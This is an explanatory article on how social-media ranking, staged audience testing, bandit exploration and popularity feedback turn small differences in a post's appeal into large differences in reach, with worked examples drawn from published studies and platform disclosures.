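Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate the problem with six job applicants. The first would be considered relevant by 80% of employers, and the share falls by one percentage point per applicant to 75% for the sixth. The top three average 79% and the bottom three 76%. Singh and Joachims estimate the attention each applicant receives with a standard formula, 1 ÷ log(1 + position).

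The paper reports that the bottom three get 30% less exposure, but its formula gives 45% less. If first place counts as 1, average exposure is 0.71 for the top three and 0.39 for the bottom three. A 4% advantage in relevance therefore brings the top three about 1.8 times as much exposure, an elasticity of about 15. The calculation assumes a pattern of attention and uses no data on actual behaviour.

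### The Reddit experiment

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured the position effect directly in a randomized experiment with 585 Reddit users in the United States. Participants saw a screenshot of ten posts from r/popular, a Reddit feed that ranks active posts from across the site. The researchers rotated the order of the posts so that different people saw the same post at different ranks. Participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they wanted to read more about, then repeated the task with two more sets.

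Placing a post at ranks 6 to 10 cut its odds of selection by about 40% compared with placing it first. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the percentage drop in selections was smaller. The published counts imply that participants selected the top post in about 36% of the feeds they saw and a typical post from the bottom half in about 23%, which is roughly a third less often.

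The decline was uneven. When the screenshots hid the numbers of upvotes and comments, posts at rank 4 did nearly as well as those at rank 1, while posts at rank 9 had 48% lower odds. When the researchers fitted a steady rate of decline, each step down the feed reduced the odds by about 6.6%.

Few participants seemed aware of the effect. Only 27 of the 585 named a post's position as a reason for their choices, while 550 named its content. Yet a post's odds of being chosen rose by about two-thirds when it moved from the bottom half of the feed to the top, compared with 40% when the participant had said they were interested in its topic.

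Rank had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. The top post apparently got more attention without seeming better to people.

The experiment measured which posts people selected rather than how many people each post reached. Participants looked at still images, had to choose at least one post and knew they were in a study. All ten posts were already popular, and nobody had to scroll through dozens of others to find the last one. The experiment may therefore understate the difference between the top of a real feed and a position much further down.

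### The Reddit audit

*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026) is an observational study of the same feed that covers those lower positions. Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, then analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. Reddit showed everybody the same order, so differences in personalization could not explain the results.

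New comments arrived more slowly at lower ranks. The rate fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and dropped sharply below that.

This pattern could simply mean that better posts rank higher. The researchers therefore compared posts that had just moved up with similar posts that had stayed where they were or fallen. They matched the posts on characteristics such as age, title wording, current rank and how quickly they were already receiving comments. Moving up at least one place increased the rate of new comments by about 8%, and moving up at least five places increased it by about 10%.

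Matching cannot rule out every other explanation. A breaking news story, for example, might both attract more comments and climb the feed, and the researchers acknowledge that such unmeasured factors could affect their estimates. They also found evidence that recent comments help a post move up, so position and popularity feedback both operate on the live feed. The experiment separated the two effects by assigning each post's rank in advance.

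## What changes when a post is tested on larger and larger audiences?

In the threshold model, the platform already knows how people will respond to a post. In practice, the platform has only a prediction for a new post, which it can check only by showing the post to people. Several platforms do this through staged testing, showing a post to a small audience first and to larger ones only if it performs well.

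### What the platforms disclose

Instagram used to rank recommended reels mainly by how an account's own followers engaged with them, so the accounts with the most followers often got the most reach. In April 2024, the company announced in *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* that it would show every eligible reel to a small audience it expected to enjoy the reel, whether or not those people followed the account. It would then show the best-performing reels to a slightly wider audience, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on.

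The change applied only to Reels, and Engadget's *Instagram's algorithm overhaul will reward ‘original content’ and penalize aggregators* noted that it was unclear exactly how it worked. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) says the change had fully launched by February 2025 and acknowledges that recommendations make each post's reach harder to predict.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, discussed the system in Semafor's podcast interview *Instagram's Adam Mosseri on TV, AI slop, and how to beat TikTok* (2025). He said Instagram sets aside some impressions to test unproven posts, according to Storyboard18's *Adam Mosseri explains how Instagram ranks posts compared to TikTok*. Pitch's *How Instagram ranks posts* reports that he compared the process to an audition but called that a simplification.

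YouTube describes something similar for Shorts. In an interview that YouTube (2023) announced on its blog, Todd Sherman, who led the Shorts team, said that the system sometimes finds a "seed audience" for a video. ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* quotes him as saying that traffic may then grow a lot or taper off, depending on how those people respond. YouTube also says on its help page that it uses fresh performance data for each video.

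The evidence for TikTok is second-hand. Mosseri, who runs a competitor, said TikTok was among the first to rely heavily on this kind of testing and that Instagram, YouTube and Facebook now all do it. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese version, has a website explaining its recommendations. According to Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, Douyin predicts people's preferences from their likes, follows, shares and viewing time. This is consistent with staged testing but does not confirm it.

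In these accounts, Instagram and YouTube don't say how large each test audience is or how well a post must do to reach the next one. Marketing sites often give exact figures. Sendible's *How Does the TikTok Algorithm Work*, for example, puts TikTok's first test at 200 to 500 views, but there is no good reason to rely on that number without a statement from TikTok. Researchers who simulate feeds also have to assume numbers. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) assumes stages of about 100 and 500 impressions.

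### Two posts and three tests

In this invented example, 10% of viewers engage with one post and 11% with another. The platform shows each post to 300 people. If at least 10.5% of them engage, it shows the post to 3,000 more. It applies the same threshold before showing the post to another 30,000 people, and again before showing it to another 300,000.

In a test on n people, the share who engage typically differs from the post's true appeal, p, by about √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For the 10% post that is 1.7 percentage points with 300 viewers, but only 0.17 points with 30,000. The bell curve then gives the approximate chance of passing:

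chance of passing ≈ Q((0.105 − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p) ÷ n))

| People in the test | Typical chance variation | 10% post passes | 11% post passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.7 points | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3,000 | 0.55 points | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 30,000 | 0.17 points | 0.002 | 0.997 |

Both posts are half a point from the pass mark. The first test can barely detect a difference that small, but the third almost always detects it.

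A post has to pass every earlier test to reach a given audience, so the chances multiply. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the chances of passing the three tests:

expected reach = 300 + 3,000 × P₁ + 30,000 × P₁P₂ + 300,000 × P₁P₂P₃

This comes to about 3,600 people for the 10% post and 164,000 for the 11% post. A post that is 1.1 times as appealing therefore reaches 46 times as many people on average, which is an elasticity of reach of about 40.

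Neither post is likely to end up near its average:

| Final reach | 10% post | 11% post |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 61% | 39% |
| 3,300 | 32% | 12% |
| 33,300 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 333,300 | 0.01% | 49% |

The better post passes every test about half the time, but 39% of the time it stops at 300 viewers. If the two posts go through the tests independently, the worse one reaches a larger audience about 16% of the time, and they tie 28% of the time.

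A single test on 300 people would produce a much smaller gap. If passing it gave a post the whole remaining audience, the 11% post would reach only about 1.6 times as many people as the 10% post. A single test on 30,000 people would separate the two almost perfectly, but the platform would have to show every upload to 30,000 people, including uploads that hardly anybody likes. With stages, a post is shown to that many people only if it has already done well in two earlier tests.

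The drawback of this efficiency is that most mistakes happen in the first test, when the evidence is weakest. A lower pass mark in that test would prevent many of them. If the platform required 9% in the first test and 10.5% after that, the better post would stop at 300 viewers only 13% of the time, and its expected reach would rise to about 234,000. The worse post's expected reach would rise to about 6,400, so the ratio between the two would fall from 46 to 36.

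### Close to the pass mark and far from it

The 46-fold gap depends on where the pass mark lies relative to the two posts' appeal. In each row below, the better post is 1.1 times as appealing as the worse one, and the pass mark is still 10.5%.

| Appeal of the two posts | Worse post's expected reach | Better post's expected reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5.5% | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| 9% and 9.9% | 860 | 2,900 | 3.4 |
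| 10% and 11% | 3,600 | 164,000 | 46 |
| 12% and 13.2% | 261,000 | 305,000 | 1.2 |
| 15% and 16.5% | 328,000 | 332,000 | 1.01 |

Staged testing greatly magnifies small differences in appeal between posts near the cutoff for advancing, but it almost erases differences of the same size between posts far from it. Two posts far below the cutoff both stop after the first test, and two far above it both reach nearly everyone.

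*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) analyses a single test with a pass mark and finds the same pattern. A small change in a post's quality affects its chance of passing most when the quality is near the mark. In a test on 300 people, raising a post's appeal from 10% to 11% adds 22 percentage points to its chance of passing, while raising it from 15% to 16% adds one point.

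Posts A and B from the earlier example have closer like rates, 4.0% and 4.2%. If the pass mark were 4.1%, their expected reach would be about 17,000 and 90,000, a ratio of 5. Adding a fourth test on the audience of 300,000, and showing posts that pass to 3 million more viewers, would raise the ratio to about 50. A 5% difference in appeal can therefore produce about a fiftyfold difference in reach, provided the pass mark falls between their like rates and the tests become large enough to distinguish the two posts.

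Instagram says that the "best-performing" reels move on and does not mention a fixed threshold, which suggests that each reel competes with others at the same stage. If so, the threshold depends on the competition, as the selection threshold does in an ordinary feed, and a reel that would advance on a quiet day might fail on a busy one.

### A staged system in use

Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, has published an unusually detailed account of its system for promoting new items, which include short videos and livestreams as well as products. *AliBoost* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages, each giving an item more impressions than the last. An item advances only if its click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click) beats the average for its category by a margin that increases at each stage. Items that fall short leave the programme and rely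 on ordinary recommendations.

The company tested the system by changing one part at a time. When it stopped removing items that failed, the number of items that reached more than 10,000 views a day fell by 12%. When it stopped promoting those that passed, the number fell by 9%. Using three stages instead of one raised the number by 9%, and a fourth stage brought no further gain. These results support the economic case for staging, at least in a shop, which is that impressions not given to weak items can go to stronger ones.

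Alibaba lets some items skip the early stages. A model first predicts how well each item will do with a large sample of users. The lowest-ranked 70% start at the first stage, the next 20% at the second and the top 10% at the third. Before anybody has seen an item, a small difference in predicted appeal can therefore change how many impressions it will get.

### The feed as a bandit problem

A platform can also update its decision after every impression instead of waiting for a test to finish. Statisticians call this kind of task a bandit problem, after a nickname for slot machines, "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and tries to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. In a feed, each post is a machine, each impression is one play, and engagement is the payout.

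Always showing the post with the best record so far is risky, because a better post may have just been unlucky. Showing every post the same number of times wastes impressions on weaker posts once the evidence is clear. Two widely used methods compromise between these approaches.

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google uses Thompson sampling on a platform with billions of users. The system reserves one slot for new or little-seen content. For each candidate, it works out the range of engagement rates that fits its record so far and draws a number at random from that range. The ten candidates with the highest draws go to the main ranking model, which picks one. Once enough people have watched a post, a filter removes it from the reserved slot, and it has to compete for the other slots.

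Suppose this method has to choose between two posts that have each had 300 impressions, one with 30 engagements and the other with 33. Their ranges of plausible engagement rates overlap so much that the post with 30 gets the higher draw about 34% of the time. At the same engagement rates, this falls to 10% of the time after 3,000 impressions each, and to about once in 30,000 draws after 30,000 impressions each. The worse post's share of impressions shrinks gradually as evidence accumulates, with no fixed cutoff.

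The second method adds a bonus to the scores of posts about which little is known. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, give the simple version that Pinterest uses:

bonus = α ÷ √(1 + β × impressions)

Here α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how quickly it shrinks. If β were 0.01, a post would have half its original bonus after 300 impressions and a tenth after 9,900. A post that viewers like can make up for the lost bonus with a good record, while a weaker one drops down the ranking.

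Pinterest also keeps a pool of new posts to explore. A post leaves the pool after collecting enough positive engagement, or when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate falls below a threshold. This second rule drops far fewer posts than the pass mark in the three-test example. If the platform dropped a post only when the top of its 95% confidence interval fell below 10.5%, the 11% post would be eliminated after 300 viewers about 2% of the time, instead of 39%. The 10% post would also survive about 93% of the time, so the platform would have to show both posts to more people to tell them apart.

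A post that falls below such a threshold may never recover. According to *Guiding the Recommender* (2026), the system then stops recommending it. Without new viewers, there is no new data to correct the estimate, even if the post was better than its early record suggested.

### How rarely a good learner shows the worse post

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how little attention an inferior option can get, in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985). They considered methods that learn well whatever the true engagement rates happen to be. Over a long run of T impressions, any such method must show the worse of two posts at least about this many times:

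impressions of the worse post ≈ ln T ÷ D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For a post with engagement rate p and a better one with rate q, it is:

D = p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Each impression of the worse post supplies, on average, D units of evidence that its rate is p rather than q. A careful learner keeps the risk of wrongly dismissing the better post to about 1 in T, which takes about ln T units of evidence. Dividing ln T by D gives the formula. Lai and Robbins also constructed methods that reach this minimum in the long run.

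For rates of 5% and 5.5%, D is about 0.000248. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so over 100 million impressions an efficient learner shows the worse post about 74,000 times. The better post gets the remaining impressions, about 99.9 million. That is roughly 1,300 times as many, although the post is only 1.1 times as appealing.

| Total impressions | Impressions of the 5% post | Impressions of the 5.5% post for each one of the 5% post |
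|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56,000 | 17 |
| 100 million | 74,000 | 1,300 |
| 10 billion | 93,000 | 108,000 |

Each hundredfold increase in T adds only about 19,000 impressions to the worse post's total. The ratio between the two posts' impressions therefore keeps growing as the platform continues to choose between them, and neither the ratio nor the elasticity has an upper limit.

The platform needs more evidence to tell apart posts that are closer in appeal. D is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the worse post's total about four times as large. Of the 100 million impressions split between posts A and B, the worse post would get about 365,000 and the better one about 270 times as many.

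The platform gains much less from this than the better post does. If it split 100 million impressions evenly between the 5% and 5.5% posts, it would get 5.25 million engagements. The efficient learner gives the better post 1,300 times the reach of the other and gets about 5.5 million engagements. That is just under 5% more than the even split, a smaller gain than the 10% difference in the posts' appeal.

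### Where real feeds depart from the model

The Lai–Robbins calculation assumes that every viewer has the same chance of engaging with a post. On a real platform that chance varies, and the first viewers are often those the system expects to like the post most. Suppose 16% of cyclists engage with the bicycle-chain video, compared with 6% of everyone else. If the first audience is all cyclists, the second half cyclists and the third one-tenth cyclists, the video's engagement rate falls from 16% to 11% and then to 7%. If the pass mark is 10.5%, the video would probably pass the first two tests and almost certainly fail the third, even though no viewer's taste had changed.

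A post's performance in a test depends heavily on how well the platform chooses the audience. When Alibaba switched off the component that directs new items to suitable users, those items' click-through rate fell by 45%. A good post can therefore perform badly if it is shown to the wrong people.

Differences between viewers can also narrow the gap, as they do under the softmax. A system that learns about cyclists and cooks separately can keep showing each group its favourite video. Pinterest's more advanced version moves toward this by estimating uncertainty from the features of each case instead of counting a post's impressions.

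The calculation also assumes that a post's appeal stays fixed. Interest in a football clip may collapse after the next match, which would make the data from its first test out of date. Viewers may also respond differently once a post looks popular.

Feedback is also messier in practice than in theory. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested bandit methods on one of the largest short-video platforms. It notes that these methods have proven mathematical advantages over simply exploiting what is already known, but that it is unclear whether those advantages hold when feedback is noisy and arrives late.

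A more basic limitation is that the formula applies only over a long run. For the 5% and 5.5% posts, when T is 10,000, it gives about 37,000 impressions of the worse one, which is impossible. Most posts never get an audience large enough for the formula to apply.

A platform also compares far more than two posts. If a thousand posts with a 5% engagement rate competed with one at 5.5%, showing each of the weaker ones 74,000 times would use 74 million of the 100 million impressions. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that divides billions of test impressions among millions of new items, which suggests an average on the order of a thousand each. After 1,000 impressions, chance typically moves a 5% engagement rate by 0.7 percentage points, more than the half-point difference between the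 posts.

Google's system therefore varies the number of test impressions each item gets. A model predicts how likely an item is to find an audience in the main feed after a given number of test impressions. Items that look likely to succeed get only as many as they seem to need, and borderline items get the maximum. For items with poor prospects, the number depends on how the first viewers respond, partly in case the prediction is wrong.

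## How does early popularity feed back into later exposure?

In staged testing, a feed uses engagement to estimate a post's appeal. Engagement can also raise exposure directly, because the feed may score a post partly on how many likes it already has, or because viewers pay more attention to a post that displays a high count. The extra exposure brings more engagement, which brings more exposure. This popularity feedback can give two posts different reach even when viewers like them equally.

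### An urn of tickets

Suppose an urn holds one ticket for each of two equally appealing posts. Each time someone opens the app, the platform draws a ticket at random, shows that post, and returns the ticket along with another for the same post. The two posts have equal chances in the first draw, but the one drawn has two of the three tickets in the second.

This feedback can be modeled as a Pólya urn. Two posts start with one ticket each. Each view goes to the post whose ticket is drawn at random, and that post then gains another ticket. After 98 views there are 100 tickets, and every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. The shares then settle down, because one more ticket hardly changes the proportions. In the long run, there is a one in five chance that one post has more than nine times as many views as the other.

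Most of the random variation in the final shares comes from the early draws. If the urn had started with 100 tickets for each post, each post's final share would typically differ from half by only about 3.5 percentage points.

Appeal enters the model if the platform adds a ticket only when the viewer engages. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar process in a "trial-offer market", where people try a product before deciding whether to buy it. Trying a product corresponds to seeing a post, and buying it to engaging. Appeal here means the paper's "quality", the chance that someone who tries a product buys it.

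Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that if the products are always listed in order of quality, the best one's share of purchases almost surely approaches 100%, however small its advantage. If two products are equally good and equally visible, their shares settle at random values, as in the first urn.

The better post wins because its tickets multiply faster. If it is 10% more appealing, its ticket count grows 10% faster in percentage terms. Leaving chance aside, and starting from one ticket each:

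better post's tickets = (worse post's tickets)^1.1

The better post has about 2,000 tickets when the worse one has 1,000, and about 4 million when the worse one has a million. For the gap to reach a hundredfold, the worse post would need 10^20 tickets, far more than any platform could supply. The theorem is correct for an endless run, but every post's run is finite.

### Weaker and stronger feedback

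In the urn, a post with twice the share gets twice the exposure. Real feedback may be weaker or stronger than that. A more general model gives each post new attention in proportion to

q × s^r

where q is the post's appeal, s is its current share of all engagement, and r sets the strength of the feedback. At r = 0, past popularity has no effect. At r = 0.5, a post with four times the share of another gets only twice the boost. At r = 1, the model is the urn again.

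In a steady state, the shares no longer change, so each post's share of new attention must equal the share it already has:

s = q × s^r ÷ K

K is the sum of q × s^r over all posts. Dividing both sides by s^r gives

s^(1−r) = q ÷ K

and raising both sides to the power 1/(1−r) gives

s = (q ÷ K)^(1/(1−r))

K is the same for every post, so each post's share is proportional to q^(1/(1−r)). The table shows what this does to small advantages.

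| r | Exponent, 1/(1−r) | Share ratio if one post is 10% more appealing | If 5% more appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 117 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 13,800 | 132 |

These ratios compare engagement. The ratios for impressions are slightly smaller because the more appealing post also gets more engagement per impression. At r = 0.9, a post that is 10% more appealing gets 2.6 times the engagement from 2.4 times the impressions.

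Posts A and B, with like rates of 4.0% and 4.2%, would end up with a hundredfold difference in reach if r were just under 0.99. But r summarizes the combined effect of ranking, visible counts and sharing, so a platform could not look it up in its settings. Any estimate would also need to be very precise, because changing r from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the gap in reach produced by a 10% advantage by a factor of more than 100.

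### How long the steady state takes

The exponent grows over repeated rounds. Suppose a feed recalculates every post's share each hour, using only that hour's engagement, and that r is 0.9. Two posts start with equal shares, but one is 10% more appealing. After one hour, the more appealing post leads by a factor of 1.1. The second hour multiplies that lead by 1.1^0.9, the third by 1.1^0.81, and so on. The exponents (1, 0.9, 0.81, ...) add up to 10, so the lead approaches 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

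At r = 0.99, each hour's contribution is 1% smaller than the last, so the exponents add up to 100. Their sum reaches 50 after 69 hours, when the better post is ahead by a factor of 117. *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) analyses this version of the model, in which popularity is measured over the latest period.

A feed that counts all engagement since a post appeared changes much more slowly, because old engagement dilutes the new. Suppose both posts start with one engagement, and again ignore chance. By the time the worse post has a million engagements, the better one has 2.1 million at r = 0.9, 3.6 million at r = 0.99 and 4 million at r = 1. The 13,800-fold gap in the table therefore arises only if the feed responds to recent popularity and the posts stay in circulation for many rounds.

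Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015) proved in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* that when r is between 0 and 1 and the products stay in fixed positions, the market converges to the shares in the formula as long as every product starts with some share. In a simulation with five songs and r no higher than 0.5, this took about 10,000 visitors. The proof, which covers cumulative counts, also applies when r is 0.99, but convergence would take impractically long.

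A post's share is proportional to (v × q)^(1/(1−r)), where v is the visibility of its position, so feedback magnifies an advantage in position as much as one in appeal. In the five-song simulation, 80% of the people who tried the best song downloaded it, compared with 60% for the worst, and the best song also had 1.4 times the visibility. At r = 0.75, the formula gives the best song 11 times the worst song's downloads, compared with about three times if both had been equally visible.

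### When an early leader locks in

When r is above 1, a post with twice the share of another gets more than twice the boost, so a less appealing post can win by getting ahead early. Suppose r is 1.25 and one of two posts is 10% more appealing. If they start with equal engagement, the more appealing post's share tends to grow. But if chance gives the other post more than about 59% of the engagement, its lead outweighs its lower appeal and its share tends to keep growing. At r = 2, the less appealing post needs only a little over 52%.

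Maldonado and colleagues proved that when r is above 1, the steady state in which every product keeps some market share is unstable. The market will usually end in a monopoly, and early events help decide which product wins. They ran 40 simulations for each of several values of r, each with 50 songs and a million visitors. The results varied little between runs when r was 1 or lower, but when r was 1.25, different songs could take over in different runs.

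The change at r = 1 is less abrupt than these three cases imply. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes a transition to monopoly that passes through hierarchical states when feedback is close to linear.

Lock-in can also happen well below r = 1 if creators respond to their own popularity. In a model by Zhu and colleagues, creators choose how much to invest in quality based on the attention they expect. In an example with three items, the market had a single outcome at r = 0.1. At r = 0.38 it could reach different outcomes depending on its starting point, and at r = 0.5 it moved towards a state in which at least one item gets almost no attention.

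A monopoly can form even when customers' tastes differ. *Market Segmentation in Online Platforms* (2015) proves that in a market with several types of customer, if products are ranked by average quality, the one with the highest weighted average ends up with the whole market. Divided tastes gave some protection under the softmax, but a shared popularity count removes it because what cyclists click affects what cooks see. A feed could restore that protection by counting engagement separately for each group, in effect running two urns.

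Popularity can be a useful guide to appeal, depending on how a feed uses it. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who can pick out the best item only from a random subset. In the simulation, careless use of popularity keeps better items from emerging, but the popularity ranking matches the quality ranking exactly when popularity is used well and users make a small effort to tell items apart.

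### When new posts keep arriving

The urn contains the same posts for ever, while a feed receives new ones every second. Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási built a model of a growing network that allows for newcomers. Its items are nodes, such as web pages, and links play the part of engagement. Each new node links to a fixed number of existing ones, choosing them with a probability proportional to

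fitness × current number of links

Fitness corresponds to appeal, and the feedback is linear, as at r = 1. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, showed that a node's links then grow as a power of time:

links = m × (t ÷ t₀)^(fitness ÷ C)

Here m is the number of links each new node makes, t is the current time, t₀ is when the node arrived, and C depends on how fitness varies across nodes. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1.255. If all nodes are equally fit, the exponent is one half and the oldest nodes have the most links.

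When fitness varies, a later node can overtake an earlier one. Suppose a node with a fitness of 0.5 arrives 10th and a node with a fitness of 1 arrives 1,000th. By the formula, the later node catches up when the network has 100,000 nodes, and each then has about 39 times as many links as it started with.

Small differences in fitness still produce modest gaps in link counts. If two nodes with fitness 0.9 and 1 arrive together, the fitter one has about twice as many links as the other after t has grown 10,000-fold. No node comes to dominate the network, because the number of nodes grows faster than any one node's link count.

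That last result depends on how fitness varies. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) explains that if fitness varies widely enough, a few nodes can get most of the links, and that researchers have found such nodes in citation networks. It also notes that the model assumes linear feedback and constant fitness. Constant fitness is a better assumption for web pages and scientific papers than for posts, which often stop interesting people within days.

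### Why three sources can outdraw seventeen

Popularity feedback can also favour a whole category of posts because the category is small. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, imagine a list of 20 news sources, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, which a site ranks by the clicks they have received. Some readers prefer the left, some prefer the right and some are indifferent. The chance that a reader clicks on a particular source is proportional to

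β^(20 − rank) × the reader's preference for that source

where β is greater than 1. If a reader likes two sources equally, the one a single rank higher is β times as likely to get the click. The model divides a reader's preference for one kind of source equally among the sources of that kind.

A smaller group of sources has an advantage because its readers' clicks are divided among fewer sources. If 30 readers want left-leaning news and only three sources supply it, each source gets about 10 of their clicks. If 17 sources supply it, each gets fewer than two. When there are only three, they therefore rank higher, where they also get clicks from readers who don't have a political preference.

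The paper proves that a small enough group of sources attracts more total traffic than a large enough group would, provided that there are enough readers and only a small share of them have a fixed preference. With 20 sources and a β of 1.22, this holds for groups of up to 9 compared with groups of 11 or more.

At that β, indifferent readers click on one of the three left-leaning sources 83% of the time if those sources rank in the top three places, but only 8% of the time if they rank in the bottom three. If there were instead seventeen left-leaning sources, all ranked below three rivals, they would together get 17% of those readers' clicks.

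These figures depend on how the model defines indifference. It assumes that indifferent readers would be equally likely to choose left or right if rank had no effect, even with three sources on one side and 17 on the other. If they instead treated all 20 sources alike apart from rank, the top three would get about 46% of their clicks at this β, and the 17 below them would get 54%. A stronger preference for top places could give the top three the majority.

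Germano and colleagues tested the prediction on 786 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Participants said whether they were cat people, dog people or neither, then chose from a list of 20 buttons to see and rate a picture of a cat or dog. The dog pictures started at the bottom of the list. The list reordered itself by popularity in four of the eight groups and stayed fixed in the rest.

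| Dog pictures among the 20 | Clicks on dogs, ranked by popularity | Clicks on dogs, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 27% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% |
| 17 | 53% | 44% |

With popularity ranking, three dog pictures drew more clicks than 17 did. Dog people made up about 55% of both groups, so their numbers cannot explain the difference. They made up 65% of the group with eight dog pictures, which may be why that group clicked on dogs the most. In a simulation with the same mix of people in every group, the dogs' share of clicks fell steadily from 75% with three dog pictures to 47% with 17.

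Each group had only about 100 people, and each version of the list ran once. When a list reorders as people click, early clicks influence later ones, so an unusual start could have affected a whole group's result. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but its size on a real feed could be quite different.

### A recommender that learns from its own choices

In all these models, the feedback works through a visible count or a ranking by popularity. A feed can create a similar loop without either, because it trains its prediction models on how people responded to what it showed them.

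Suppose 10% of viewers like each of two videos, but the platform has shown one to 10,000 people and the other to 100. The first has about 1,000 likes and the second about 10. A system that learns from likes alone would rate the first as much more appealing. Dividing likes by impressions would correct that mistake, but the result could still understate the second video's appeal if the 100 people were the wrong audience or saw the video low in their feeds.

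Researchers call this mixture of people's preferences and the system's earlier choices algorithmic confounding. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied it in simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At every step, new items arrived and each user picked one item, influenced by personal taste and the recommender's ranking.

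When the researchers trained a recommender once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then drifted back towards the level of similarity that perfect recommendations would have produced. When they retrained it at every step on all the accumulated data, the choices became more alike than they needed to be for users to get what they wanted. This happened with every type of recommender except one that chose at random. The users who lost most tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

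Retraining also magnified each system's effect on how unequally users' choices were spread across items. Two systems could make users' choices equally similar yet produce different amounts of inequality between items, so similarity alone doesn't show how much more attention the most popular posts get.

### When tastes change too

Exposure may also change what viewers like. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study from Harvard and Facebook, models a viewer and a recommender that adapt to each other. The recommender gives each item a score, converts the score into a predicted chance of a like, and uses the softmax to choose what to show. After each response, it adjusts its estimate of the viewer's tastes.

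The viewer's tastes also shift. Items with positive scores become slightly more likely to get a like than the system predicted, and those with negative scores slightly less likely. The system corrects its prediction, the viewer's tastes move a little further, and the process repeats.

Kalimeris and colleagues proved that under mild conditions this process has no stable equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is the state in which every item scores zero, and any departure from that state grows. When the items' features are uncorrelated, all scores that start above zero keep rising and all those that start below zero keep falling. In simulations, the predicted chance of a like moved towards 1 for some items and towards 0 for the rest.

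Under a softmax, scaling up the scores widens the gaps in exposure. At a temperature of 0.05, if two videos' scores are 0.05 apart, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to get a slot. Doubling both scores makes it 7.4 times as likely. But this happens within one person's feed. If amplification pushes some viewers towards cooking and others towards cycling, it may not give any single post much more reach overall.

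The result depends on the assumption that exposure changes what viewers like. If it didn't, the system's predictions in this model would already be right, and the average score would not change.

Facebook tested a remedy with two groups of about 37,000 users each, all of whom had been seeing a lot of borderline sexual content, meaning videos that came close to nudity without breaking the rules. For one group, it multiplied those videos' scores by 0.1. Over three weeks, that group saw less of the content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the system had been showing these users more of the content than was good for engagement, but it does not show that their tastes had shifted.

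### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' scores for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it altered at most about 1 in 400 of a day's recommendations.

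The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 2.18% more time on the app overall and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. Their total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for the next six weeks, and their late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers think the platform had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that data, and the system changed what it recommended. This is popularity feedback in reverse, since a lack of exposure prevents the engagement that would have led to more exposure.

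Changes in people's feeds fit this explanation. Over the following eight weeks, gaming videos' share of recommendations rose by 3.9%, while the share for books and reading fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans were already seeing before the experiment. The boost did not affect live streams, and time spent on them stayed the same, so the reminders probably did not simply make people like the app more.

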